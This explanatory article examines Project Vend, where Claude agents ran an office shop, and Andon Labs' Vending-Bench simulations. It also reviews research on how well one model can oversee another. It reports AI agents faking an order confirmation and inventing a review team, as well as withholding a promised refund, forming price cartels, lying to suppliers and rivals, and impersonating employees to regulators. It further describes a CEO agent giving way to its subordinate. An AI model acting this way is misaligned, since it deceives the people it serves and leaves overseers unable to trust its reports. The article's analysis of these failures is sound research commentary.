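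However, two branches could promise the last item in stock to different customers if neither had recorded the sale yet. The branches also didn't protect Claude from being tricked within a long thread. Backlund said Claude was usually good at resisting tricks of one or two messages but always seemed to believe a story built up over ten or more.

### Looking up the price first

Anthropic lists "forcing Claudius to follow procedures" among its most effective changes. In phase one, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In phase two, Anthropic prompted it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

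Suppose an employee asks for a box of Japanese rice crackers. The supplier charges $25 including shipping and takes eight days to deliver. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Without research | With research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claudius's quote | $18, in three days | $40, in ten days |
| Result if the customer buys | $7 loss, five days late | $15 profit, two days early |
| Result if the customer declines | No loss | No loss |
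| Result if the customer keeps the box and gets a full refund | $25 loss | $25 loss |

The research turns a bad sale into a good one, or prevents the sale if the customer thinks $40 is too much. It doesn't limit the cost of a refund, though a customer whose crackers arrive early has less reason to ask for one.

Anthropic said it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures give an organisation a memory of past mistakes. This applies especially to an agent with a limited context window. A new branch of Claudius may have no record of the metal cubes, but it starts with an instruction to check what things cost.

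Petersson had made a similar suggestion in an August 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Asked how he would improve a vending agent's results, he said he would encourage it to stick to plans that worked, such as ordering ten units a week of a product that sold reliably, and to keep only a few slots in the machine for experiments. Backlund agreed, but warned that a fixed workflow would not be enough because the real world is messy.

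### A supplier's page or a second opinion

The research requirement was an instruction in a prompt, as perhaps was the CEO's 50% margin rule, but following the research requirement gave Claudius new information. A supplier's listed price does not depend on how Anthropic trained Claude, so if it is wrong, it is unlikely to be wrong in the same way as Claude's guess. If Claudius had instead asked Seymour Cash whether $18 sounded right for the crackers, the CEO might have guessed from the same training and agreed.

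A CEO running on the same model could still have been a useful check on prices if it had opened the supplier's page itself. Even with the same judgment, it would then have had a fact that Claudius lacked. A CEO that only heard Claudius's account had much less information.

The facts an agent relies on also have to come from outside the agent, because it may say it has checked when it hasn't. Andon Labs found that agents sometimes gave customers false information because they failed to use a tool to verify it. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent that said an order was on its way before contacting the supplier. When Andon Labs asked for the order confirmation, the agent sent itself an email that looked like one and forwarded it to them.

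Another of Andon Labs' agents, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, invented a review procedure. It told Petersson that a pricing and finance team checked every price change, with input from at least two members. The team did not exist, and when Petersson asked who was on it, the agent made up four names.

Real research also has limits. Seymour Cash had looked up two onion wholesalers before it offered the price-lock contract, but it didn't consider what the shop would lose if onion prices rose. Claudius couldn't have learned from a supplier's page whether a customer with a sad story deserved a refund. Some of Anthropic's staff tried to buy gold bars from the shop below the market price to profit from the difference. Claudius could find the price of gold with a quick search, but it would still have to refuse the sale.

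This fits Anthropic's overall verdict on phase two, which was that Claudius got much better at finding goods, setting sensible prices and completing sales when customers acted in good faith, but its eagerness to please still made it easy for others to exploit. The research requirement could correct a bad guess about costs, but it gave Claudius no reason to stop being generous once it knew them.

### How much each change contributed

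Anthropic's view that Clothius and the procedures helped deserves some weight because it comes from people who watched the shop every day, but Anthropic published no figures that isolate the effect of either.

Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish the stronger claim in one of The Decoder's headings, that structure drives profitability more than raw intelligence. Both additions came alongside newer models, which may have been better at following procedures and designing merchandise. Anthropic also says the research tools themselves helped a lot.

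If Clothius was one of the two operations agents in Andon Labs' August report, it started well before the steady profits, so the timing of its arrival explains them no better than the timing of the CEO's does.

Andon Labs could learn more by running two shops with the same model and procedures, one in which Claudius has the design tools and another in which Clothius has them. A similar pair, one with the research requirement and one without, would test the procedures. Backlund told Latent Space in 2026 that the company had explored "too little" which arrangements of agents make sense, though by then Seymour Cash and Claudius had begun to split the work.

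## The same roles on the newer models of 2026

Seymour Cash and Claudius were still working together in spring 2026, on a newer Claude model. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reported around then that the machine at Anthropic's headquarters was still running. Backlund told Latent Space that the pair were on the latest Sonnet model, probably Sonnet 4.6. He spoke as Andon Labs was opening a café in Stockholm, which dates his account to about the end of April.

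The two titles stayed the same while the model behind them changed, which makes this a natural experiment, though a rough one because the agents' duties changed too.

### New projects and daily requests

According to Backlund, Seymour Cash, the CEO, now handled new projects, while Claudius handled day-to-day requests. For example, Seymour Cash was organising the sale of a mystery box by itself. Claudius also had less need to be stopped from quoting low prices.

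In 2025 the CEO mainly reviewed Claudius's proposals and usually approved them. A CEO with its own products is more like Clothius, the merchandise agent. That role probably suits two copies of one model better, but it leaves the mystery box without a reviewer. If Seymour Cash set a bad price for it, only its subordinate, Claudius, would be in a position to object.

Backlund gave no figures, and his remark about low quotes doesn't cover refunds or store credits, which were the larger problem once the CEO arrived. He credited the newer models, but Claudius had also been under instructions to research prices since phase two. He also didn't say whether Andon Labs had assigned the new duties or the agents had taken them on by themselves. If Andon Labs rewrote the prompts, the division of duties is weak evidence about the model.

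In June, Petersson told Lichtenberg that he didn't think humans could do much better at running the office machine. He had earlier told Latent Space that models were still far worse than a decent human at the simulated version. These statements could both be true, because the simulation has dishonest suppliers and no ceiling on profit, while demand for snacks in an office lunchroom is limited.

### Two agents and one checkout

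The agents could use a browser to order from sites like Amazon. A couple of weeks before the interview, Backlund saw them discussing which of them should buy something. Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy the item, said that Seymour Cash had full control of the situation, and ordered Claudius to step away.

Claudius had already begun the checkout and didn't read the CEO's command until it was too late. Its report that it had just ordered the item appeared in Slack directly after the command. Seymour Cash answered that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders, and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job later. Petersson said Andon Labs expected the CEO to fire Claudius.

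The agents agreed that the shop should buy the item, even though the episode looks like a quarrel. They had different information about who was buying it, because Claudius was partway through the purchase when the order came. Agents from two different companies would have conflicted in the same way, so the episode is poor evidence either that the two agents judge differently or that they share a blind spot.

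The purchase had very likely started before the command, since it went through only moments later. Seymour Cash could have asked about that before accusing Claudius of disobedience. Backlund did not describe the first two offences. They may have been similar mix-ups, in which case the CEO had misread the same problem three times, or Claudius may really have ignored an order. Seymour Cash stayed stern more consistently here than in the discount discussions of 2025, though this time it heard no sad story about a customer.

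Software could prevent these collisions by requiring an agent to claim a purchase before starting the checkout and refusing any second claim. Firing Claudius would have helped much less, because its replacement would presumably have been another copy of the same model that read its messages just as late.

### The shop and the café

Andon Labs also put agents in charge of larger businesses in 2026. An agent called Luna ran Andon Market, a retail store in San Francisco with a three-year lease, and an agent called Mona ran the café in Stockholm. Lichtenberg reports that each business has a lead agent acting as a kind of CEO, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics.

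It is unclear whether the lead agents and their sub-agents run on the same model. Petersson told Latent Space that basically the same agent runs the vending machines, the shop and the café, but he seems to have meant the software around the model. Luna told Sherwood News that it was Claude. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but SFGate, a San Francisco news site, also says that Claude powers Luna, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). None of these accounts names the sub-agents' model.

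Luna may run partly on another company's model. AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Luna* describes a Claude model that makes the decisions and a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, that handles spoken conversation. The page identifies the Claude model as Sonnet 3.5, which was already old by then, so it may be wrong about the rest. Even if it is right about the Google model, that model does not review Luna's decisions.

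Many of the mistakes in these businesses were failures to keep track of things:

- Luna lost track of its scheduling tools and began keeping the schedule in its own text files. It then announced that the shop closed at weekends to let the team recharge, although it had scheduled staff to work on those days.
- Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after forgetting the policy it had written itself, as Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports.
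- Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). It also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

The late worker shows the risk of inferring an agent's character from its decisions. A manager that tolerates 17 late arrivals looks indulgent, as Claudius did with its customers, but an agent that has lost track of its own rules can do the same without being lenient. A second copy of the model with the attendance policy in front of it might have acted weeks earlier. It might also have caught the weekend closures sooner, since anyone could have spotted them by opening the scheduling tool.

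The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. Some of that came from Mona's good salesmanship, such as getting a startup to pay $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The shop did worse. Luna had $100,000 at the opening in April and $60,000 left by September, and SFGate's reporter found that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Felix, a clerk there, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Comparing these results with the office shop's doesn't show which models are better, because a store with rent and staff is harder to run than a fridge in a lunchroom.

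Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS. Claudius had invented people and meetings in phase one, but apparently out of confusion. Mona's impersonation was closer to the behavior Andon Labs was by then finding in its simulations.

### Simulated shops without the indulgence

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may try to cheat it, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. According to the system prompt, the agent works for Vendings and Stuff, a name that also appeared on hats that lost the office shop money, and only its final bank balance will count.

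In a second version, the Arena, several agents run competing machines at one location. They share suppliers and can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own balance.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Andon Labs tested in February 2026, performed well but behaved badly. It told a customer that it would refund about $3.50 for a faulty product but never did, reasoning that every dollar mattered and that it could skip the payment. The refund was less than 0.05% of its average final balance. In the Arena, it organised competitors into a cartel to keep prices up, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that it also steered rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

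Later models did not simply continue in that direction:

| Model | Average final balance, machine run alone | Conduct in Andon Labs' simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Withheld a promised refund, misled rivals, formed cartels |
| Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Fixed prices less often; no deception found |
| Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Started cartels, lied to a supplier |
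| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Coordinated prices with rivals |

The balances are averages of five runs. The $245 difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 means little, since Andon Labs reports a margin of more than $1,000 either way for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later beat them all with $15,515.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model behaved better but did worse at business. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, and in one case raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It was also easy to cheat, and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". So a newer Claude can be more gullible than an older one, and a manager running on Opus 4.8 would be a poor choice to check a shopkeeper's suppliers.

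Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text the model writes to itself before acting. Andon Labs suspects that at the highest setting the model filled its context window too often and lost information each time the software condensed the contents. If so, one setting can make one copy of a model much more competent than another with identical weights, even when both have the same role.

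Some of the deception returned with Fable 5. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could control the rival's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another set of business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

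Less detail is available about Opus 5. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that it competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in the Arena, with all three emailing under pseudonyms. The agents began coordinating prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. The article gives Opus 5's balance in this contest as $11,182, but Andon Labs lists that sum for the test without rivals, so the article probably confused the two tests.

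### Would the office pair behave like this?

Unlike these simulations, the office shop had real customers who could complain to Andon Labs, and its agents dealt with the same staff every week. Claudius had to serve those people as well as make money, whereas the simulated agent had only one goal, which it was scored on. Claudius also had a manager with a stake in the same shop, while the agents in the Arena faced rivals.

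The models also often noticed that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were simulated anyway. Backlund said that when Andon Labs told a model its actions affected nobody, it behaved even worse. This suggests that a model may behave better in the real office shop if it can tell that shop from a simulated one, but Petersson said he wouldn't want to bet on that.

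Still, the trained habits that Claude agents share had clearly changed. The 2025 model Sonnet 4.5, which ran the office shop late in phase two, was soft enough to give away the newsroom's snacks, but it turned down collusion in the simulation because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Opus 4.8 also turned down some collusion, but Andon Labs found that it seemed to do so mostly to avoid punishment.

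Petersson counted Sonnet 4.6 among the models that behaved aggressively in simulation. If the office pair were running on it in spring 2026, they had the same tendency, yet Backlund's stories from the office involve a mystery box and a muddled order, and no unpaid refunds. The setting may have curbed the tendency, or the team may have missed the relevant messages, since they only skim the logs.

If the tendency did appear in the shop, Claudius might ask its CEO, Seymour Cash, whether it could quietly skip a $3.50 refund. In 2025 the CEO's instructions to put profit first at least worked against the model's eagerness to please. On a model like Opus 4.6 they would reinforce its habits, and Seymour Cash would have even less reason to object to skipping the refund than it had to object to a customer's hard-luck story. Both agents might then be ruthless, just as the earlier pair were both indulgent.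 This is only an inference, because in the Vending-Bench tests each agent ran its own machine without a manager.

Different instructions for the CEO might help. Petersson told Latent Space that models became less aggressive as Andon Labs toned down the prompt, and that the misconduct stopped when the prompt said the agent would be scored only on ethics. A CEO told to protect customers could therefore oppose skipping the refund at first. But Andon Labs changed the prompts of agents that made their own decisions, so its results don't show whether such a CEO would stay opposed while Claudius argued about the money.

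Claude agents do not always side with each other. In one Arena run, Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor, which Petersson thought was another Claude model, into a dependent wholesale customer and threatened to cut off its supply. Those agents had separate balances to protect, but Seymour Cash and Claudius shared one shop, so a dishonest saving would have counted as a success for both.

The Arena runs give one hint about using another company's model as the manager. In the five runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted one. Their responses resemble a reviewer approving or refusing a colleague's bad idea, although both models were competitors that stood to gain from accepting. The result doesn't make an OpenAI model a safe choice in general, because GPT-5.6 Sol was proposing a minimum price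 of its own by August.

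## Possible reasons why the CEO and the shopkeeper agreed so often

Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, approved about eight in nine of Claudius's requests for leniency. The two also agreed about the onion contract, in their overnight talk of transcendence and, eventually, about the forged board papers. Both ran on the same model, which is the obvious explanation, but the agreement alone doesn't show that this was the cause. Most of the other explanations would apply just as well to a CEO agent running on another company's model.

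### The explanations on offer

Anthropic gives two separate reasons. The first is that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which made sense because both used the same underlying model. Anthropic also suspects that the agents' training to be helpful led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Other companies train their models to be helpful too. By August 2025 Andon Labs had used six language models in its vending machines, and it found all its agents very sycophantic (too ready to please). A CEO from another company might therefore have had different blind spots from Claudius and still been too lenient with customers.

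Petersson hypothesized to Latent Space that when two agents talk for hours, their own messages fill the context and crowd out anything from outside, and both then settle back into the helpful assistant they are "deep down". If he is right, the agents should agree more as a conversation goes on, and a message from a customer or supplier should interrupt this shift.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs said Claudius might have unravelled in the newsroom test because its context window filled up, which made it easier to lose track of goals and rules. Backlund told Latent Space that almost the main lesson of the first Vending-Bench simulation was that models break down when their context windows are very full. Petersson's hypothesis concerns who wrote the text an agent reads, rather than how much of it there is. The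 newsroom agents had plenty of outside text, since about 70 journalists wrote to the shop, so Petersson's hypothesis fits the overnight conversations better than the newsroom test.

Logan Graham of Anthropic also told the *Journal* that the shop's model had fewer guardrails than the Claude models the public uses. That could have made either agent easier to fool, but it doesn't explain why the CEO dropped a correct suspicion.

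The CEO may also have agreed so often because its prompt was poor. Anthropic wrote that a CEO needs to be "well-calibrated" and that a more disciplined one might have made the shop more money, and firmer prompting later stopped some of Seymour Cash's habits. The original prompt wasn't weak, since Andon Labs had pushed the agent "super hard" towards profit, but it may have focused on the wrong things. For example, an instruction to build an empire gives a CEO no guidance on what evidence to ask for when a customer wants a refund.

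The CEO may also have known too little. It seems to have learned about many customers only from Claudius, which already favored them. Neither company offers this explanation, but the newsroom messages give it some support. Seymour Cash demanded that Rob, Ashley, Caitlin or Joanna confirm the board meeting. The forged notes named people in the Slack channel as board members, so the CEO may well have taken the four names from those notes. Joanna was presumably Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine and was a sensible person to ask. Rob was probably Rob Barry, who had already persuaded the earlier Claudius to charge nothing.

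| Explanation | Who offers it | Case it fits best | Would it affect a CEO on another model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared blind spots | Anthropic | Onion contract | Less |
| Training to be helpful | Anthropic, Petersson | Discounts and refunds | Probably |
| Agents' own words fill the context | Petersson | Overnight conversations | Probably, depending on the model |
| Context window too full | Anthropic, Andon Labs | Forged board papers | Yes |
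| Poor CEO prompt | Anthropic, in part | Refunds in place of discounts | Yes |
| CEO knew mainly what Claudius told it | Neither company | Hard-luck stories | Yes |

If shared blind spots were the only cause, the agents would agree from the first message, as they apparently did about the onions. But in the discount discussions that Backlund described, and with the board papers, the CEO objected at first, so something in the conversation must have changed its position. The shared model could still be part of the reason if two copies of one model are especially good at persuading each other.

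### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two agents misses a fault with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both agents always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

The p² is the chance that two unrelated reviewers both miss it. The rest is the extra overlap: each miss is a yes-or-no event with variance p(1 − p), and multiplying this by the correlation gives the covariance. If both agents miss 20% of faults, the results are:

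| Correlation r | Faults that both miss | Share of the first agent's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The last column equals (1 − p)(1 − r). Halfway to perfect correlation, the second agent has lost half its value.

A reviewer can miss many more faults and be just as effective if its errors are unrelated to Claudius's. If Claudius misses 20% of faults and an unrelated CEO misses 60%, both miss 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. The result is also 12% if the CEO is a copy of Claudius that misses only 20% but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with Claudius's. The formula leaves out false alarms, which also matter because a CEO that refused everything would miss no faults but would ruin the shop.

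Most of the explanations above would raise r. Shared training raises it before the agents talk, persuasion raises it as they talk, and a CEO that relies on Claudius for its facts would have a high r whatever model it ran on. A poor prompt may instead raise the CEO's own rate of misses. Nobody can calculate r for the shop, because neither company has published which of the 900 or so requests were bad.

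### How often different models make the same mistake

Different language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

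In that larger set, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Andon Labs could therefore have used a CEO model from another company and still gotten one that was nearly the same as the shopkeeper.

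These percentages are not values of r, which measures whether two agents fail on the same cases. In a test closer to a manager's work, twenty models used résumés to rate how well candidates fitted jobs, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates the correlation, because any quirk in a human rating counts as an error for both models.

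Similarity also affects how one model marks another's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accurate models resemble each other partly because they give the same correct answers, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

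In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so more capable models may not work better as a pair.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these studies to a CEO approving proposals. It tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, with one model answering and another accepting or rejecting the answers. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 70% of Claudius's quotes were sound, and 80% of the quotes the CEO accepted were sound, the CEO's gain would be 10 percentage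 points.

Models gained least when they checked their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. A checker accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the ones it was checking. Extra training in reasoning made models better at solving problems and at checking other families' work, but reduced what they gained from checking their own.

Self-checking helped the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families a little, but barely helped the stronger Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Lu and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already checked their work, since they wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1 or 2% for the older models. If so, having a second copy of a model check an answer can be useless because the first has already checked it.

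Checkers also helped more with logic and mathematics than with factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A CEO should therefore be more helpful in working out what the onion contract could cost than in remembering a law about onions. Seymour Cash did neither, though it was writing the contract rather than checking it.

These studies measure how much models' judgments overlap before any discussion. That overlap is probably at least as large between two copies of one model as between two different models from the same company. None of the studies gave two copies of one model opposing jobs and let them talk to each other.

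### Teams of copies and mixed teams

Discussion between copies doesn't seem to add much. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three. Each model first looked at a photograph of a jar and estimated alone how many plastic disks it held. The three then discussed the number for up to ten rounds, in messages of about seven words, and tried to agree.

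In groups with one model from each company, the agreed number had a squared error (on a logarithmic scale) about 16% lower than that of the average of the three first guesses. Three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking, whichever company made it. The same happened when the models judged papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and their judgments were compared with the human reviewers' decisions.

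That supports using a mixed pair, but the mixed group did not always do best. Three copies of Google's model did better than the mixed group on the jars, and Claude Haiku's ratings without any discussion beat the mixed group's verdicts on the papers. If one model is clearly best at a task, adding weaker models can make the results worse, and the best model changed with the task. Andon Labs could not have known in advance which model would judge refunds best.

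Talking to each other didn't make the copies worse either. Short, businesslike exchanges between copies seem harmless, at least when none of them is pleading on a customer's behalf.

Role prompts are harder to judge. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared teams of up to 16 agents on seven sets of questions. Some teams used copies of one model and others mixed three small open models. Some agents also got roles, such as expert mathematician or careful logician. The best average accuracy of each kind of team was:

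| Team | Voting | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies, no roles | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Copies with different roles | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Different models, no roles | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Different models with different roles | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Giving the agents different roles added about half a percentage point on its own, and using different models added about six. Roles helped much more when the models also differed, adding another five or six points. Two agents that differed in both model and role did better than 16 identical ones.

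The comparison is somewhat biased toward the mixed teams. The figures for copies are averages over three models, including the weakest, so a mixed team could do better simply by including the strongest model.

Yang and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' written reasoning was, on a scale where 1 means that all the agents wrote much the same thing. On one set of science questions with voting, copies of one model without roles scored 1.20 for variety and 81.3% for accuracy, copies with roles scored 1.35 and 81.5%, and mixed models scored 1.25 and 83.8%. Assigning roles made the agents sound more different from one another than mixing models did, but improved their accuracy less. Seymour Cash's talk of discipline and empire fits this pattern well.

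Other results are less favorable to mixed teams. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that debate teams combining different small models only occasionally beat the best single-model team. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) combined five agents on a Qwen model with five on a Llama model and had them debate hard mathematics problems for three rounds. The mixed team got 33.7% right, while a team using only the Qwen model got 58.8%. Agents in the mixed teams also deferred to each other about as often as agents in single-model teams did.

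Debate can also make results more uniform, even when the agents run on different models. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), teams of different models came up with better ideas when they debated than when they voted, but the ideas from separate sessions were more alike. On one task, quality rose from 79.2 to 85.6, while the score for variety fell from 3.41 to 3.29. Giving each agent its own "cognitive lens", a set way of looking at the problem, raised variety to 3.91 and kept quality almost as high. Instructions can evidently keep agents' ideas different in a discussion when the goal is a wide range of ideas, but this may not carry over to a shop, where a refund needs one decision.

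Most of these team studies tested models far smaller than the Claude Sonnet models in the shop, and tested them on questions with a right answer. They are better evidence about knowledge and reasoning than about kindness to customers.

### Agents that take over each other's roles

Researchers at Salesforce studied conversations that were more like the discount discussions. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents with different interests, mostly a buyer and a seller negotiating over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. They looked for "echoing", in which an agent drops its own role and starts to talk or decide like its partner. For example, a hotel customer might begin putting together a package as if it worked for the hotel.

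Echoing occurred in 5 to 70% of the sales conversations, depending on the model and the setting, and began on average between the seventh and eighth turns. The buyers included Claude Sonnet 4, one of the shop's two models in phase two, and its echoing also began at about turn eight. Every seller in the study ran on a model from OpenAI or Google, so when Sonnet 4 gave up its role, it was talking to an agent that was not Claude.

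This supports Petersson's emphasis on conversation and suggests that the shared model is not a complete explanation. In Backlund's account, Seymour Cash started out protecting the shop's margins but ended up siding with the customer, which looks a lot like echoing. But this drift can start well before a context window is full or two agents have talked for hours.

The study also tested stronger prompts. The firmest told the buyer that it was "not responsible for the hotel's business success" and should look after only the customer. Prompts like this helped some models, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations whatever the prompt. Letting models reason before they answered reduced the average echoing rate only from 37.7% to 32.8%. Andon Labs' "super hard" prompt may well have worn off in the same way.

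Shekkizhar and colleagues had more success when they made each agent fill in a field stating its role in every message. Echoing fell to about 9% in the OpenAI and Claude models they tested this on. Seymour Cash often agreed with the shopkeeper even though its published list of priorities opens with its title, so labeling an agent's role doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it. The field may work because the agent has to fill it in every time, including when it is about to give in.

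Echoing was much rarer in medical consultations between agents playing a doctor and a patient. The researchers suggest that the doctor's clear authority may help both agents stay in their roles. Seymour Cash gave way to Claudius despite having clear authority over it, though the doctor and patient agents also had less to disagree about.

Echoing would be easy to miss in a shop. About 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed deal, and those in which an agent echoed its partner lasted only about one turn longer than the rest. Similarly, a log that recorded only "CEO approved refund" would not show whether the CEO had echoed the shopkeeper.

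### When a copy does catch the mistake

A second copy's one advantage over the first is that it reads the first copy's work as somebody else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either into a model's own unfinished answer or into a user's message. On average, 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%.

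Claudius's proposals reached Seymour Cash as messages from another agent, so the CEO should have been better able to spot a mistake than Claudius was. But Tsui planted most of the errors in his tests. When he showed models errors that they had made themselves and failed to correct, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. If a CEO that misses 20% of faults caught the same share of the errors Claudius missed, r would be between about 0.87 and 0.95 by the formula above. This estimate is rough because the errors Tsui used were in mathematics and facts, and some may have been beyond the models' knowledge.

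In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested what a reviewer should be allowed to read. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and Song added 150 errors to them. The same model then reviewed them under different conditions. The F1 score combines the share of errors a reviewer found with the share of its complaints that were correct.

| What the reviewer had in front of it | F1 score |
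| --- | --- |
| Only the finished piece, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The whole session that produced the piece | 27.1% |
| The original request and the piece, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The whole session and its own first review | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the old one, but not reliably better than a single review in the old one. Its lead over the reviewer that had also read the original request could be due to chance. Song, who worked alone, reported larger advantages in a first version but withdrew them after finding he couldn't verify the records of one run. Even the best reviewer found only about 27% of the errors.

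The result modestly supports letting a fresh copy of the CEO decide each request without seeing Claudius's plea. Seymour Cash and Claudius kept discussing a request in the same channel, so each time they reconsidered it, they could see all the earlier arguments.

Outside information probably matters more. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier research, found no general success when models tried to correct mistakes using feedback from other prompted models, but good results in tasks with reliable outside feedback. The supplier prices that Claudius had to look up in phase two are an example of such feedback.

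### Why reminders from people helped

Reminders from staff and well-meaning customers steadied Andon Labs' agents, which is puzzling because Claudius already had a CEO to remind it about profit.

The content of the reminder can't have been enough by itself. Seymour Cash sent Claudius targets and margin rules, and refunds still tripled. Andon Labs' software also prompted the agents every day to reflect on their goals and actions. This daily message was mainly for monitoring and may never have mentioned profit, but it evidently didn't prevent the $1 Cybertruck.

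The reminders from people may have been more specific than the CEO's. To say whether its Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent behind the Cybertruck offer had to compare what the orders would cost with what customers were paying, whereas it could agree to the CEO's "Execute with discipline" without calculating anything. If this is the reason, a CEO agent could have done as well by asking whether each deal was financially viable.

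Who was asking may also have mattered. In its alarmed message to Andon Labs, the agent mentioned a warning from "Craig (trusted advisor)", so it gave some weight to Craig's standing. But customers had also talked the agent into its worst decisions, so people could steer the agents towards good or bad decisions, depending on what they wanted.

Interruption may help regardless of who interrupts. When Tsui added the single word "Wait" after a model's mistake, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. The word contains no facts and no instruction about profit, and it doesn't have to come from a person. These were mostly mathematics problems, and a model that stops to reconsider a refund might only return to its sympathy for the customer. Still, the human reminders could have helped partly by interrupting the agent's run of enthusiastic messages. Claudius and Seymour Cash answered enthusiasm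 with more enthusiasm, so neither provided that interruption.

Andon Labs could distinguish these possibilities by varying whether a staff member, Seymour Cash or a timer sends the same question, such as "What will this order cost us?" If only the staff's messages worked, the source would matter. If all three worked equally well, a better question would help the shop more than a CEO would. Andon Labs doesn't report how often the reminders succeeded, so the size of the effect is unknown.

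### The comparisons Project Vend lacked

Anthropic and Andon Labs report no trial of four set-ups that would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Set-up | Result that would be informative |
| --- | --- |
| CEO on another company's model | If it refuses bad deals that Seymour Cash approved, from the first message on, shared blind spots were important |
| CEO on Claude with its own access to the accounts | If it catches more bad requests, Seymour Cash knew too little |
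| A second Claudius as reviewer, without the title or the profit-first prompt | If it approves the same requests as Seymour Cash, the CEO role added nothing |
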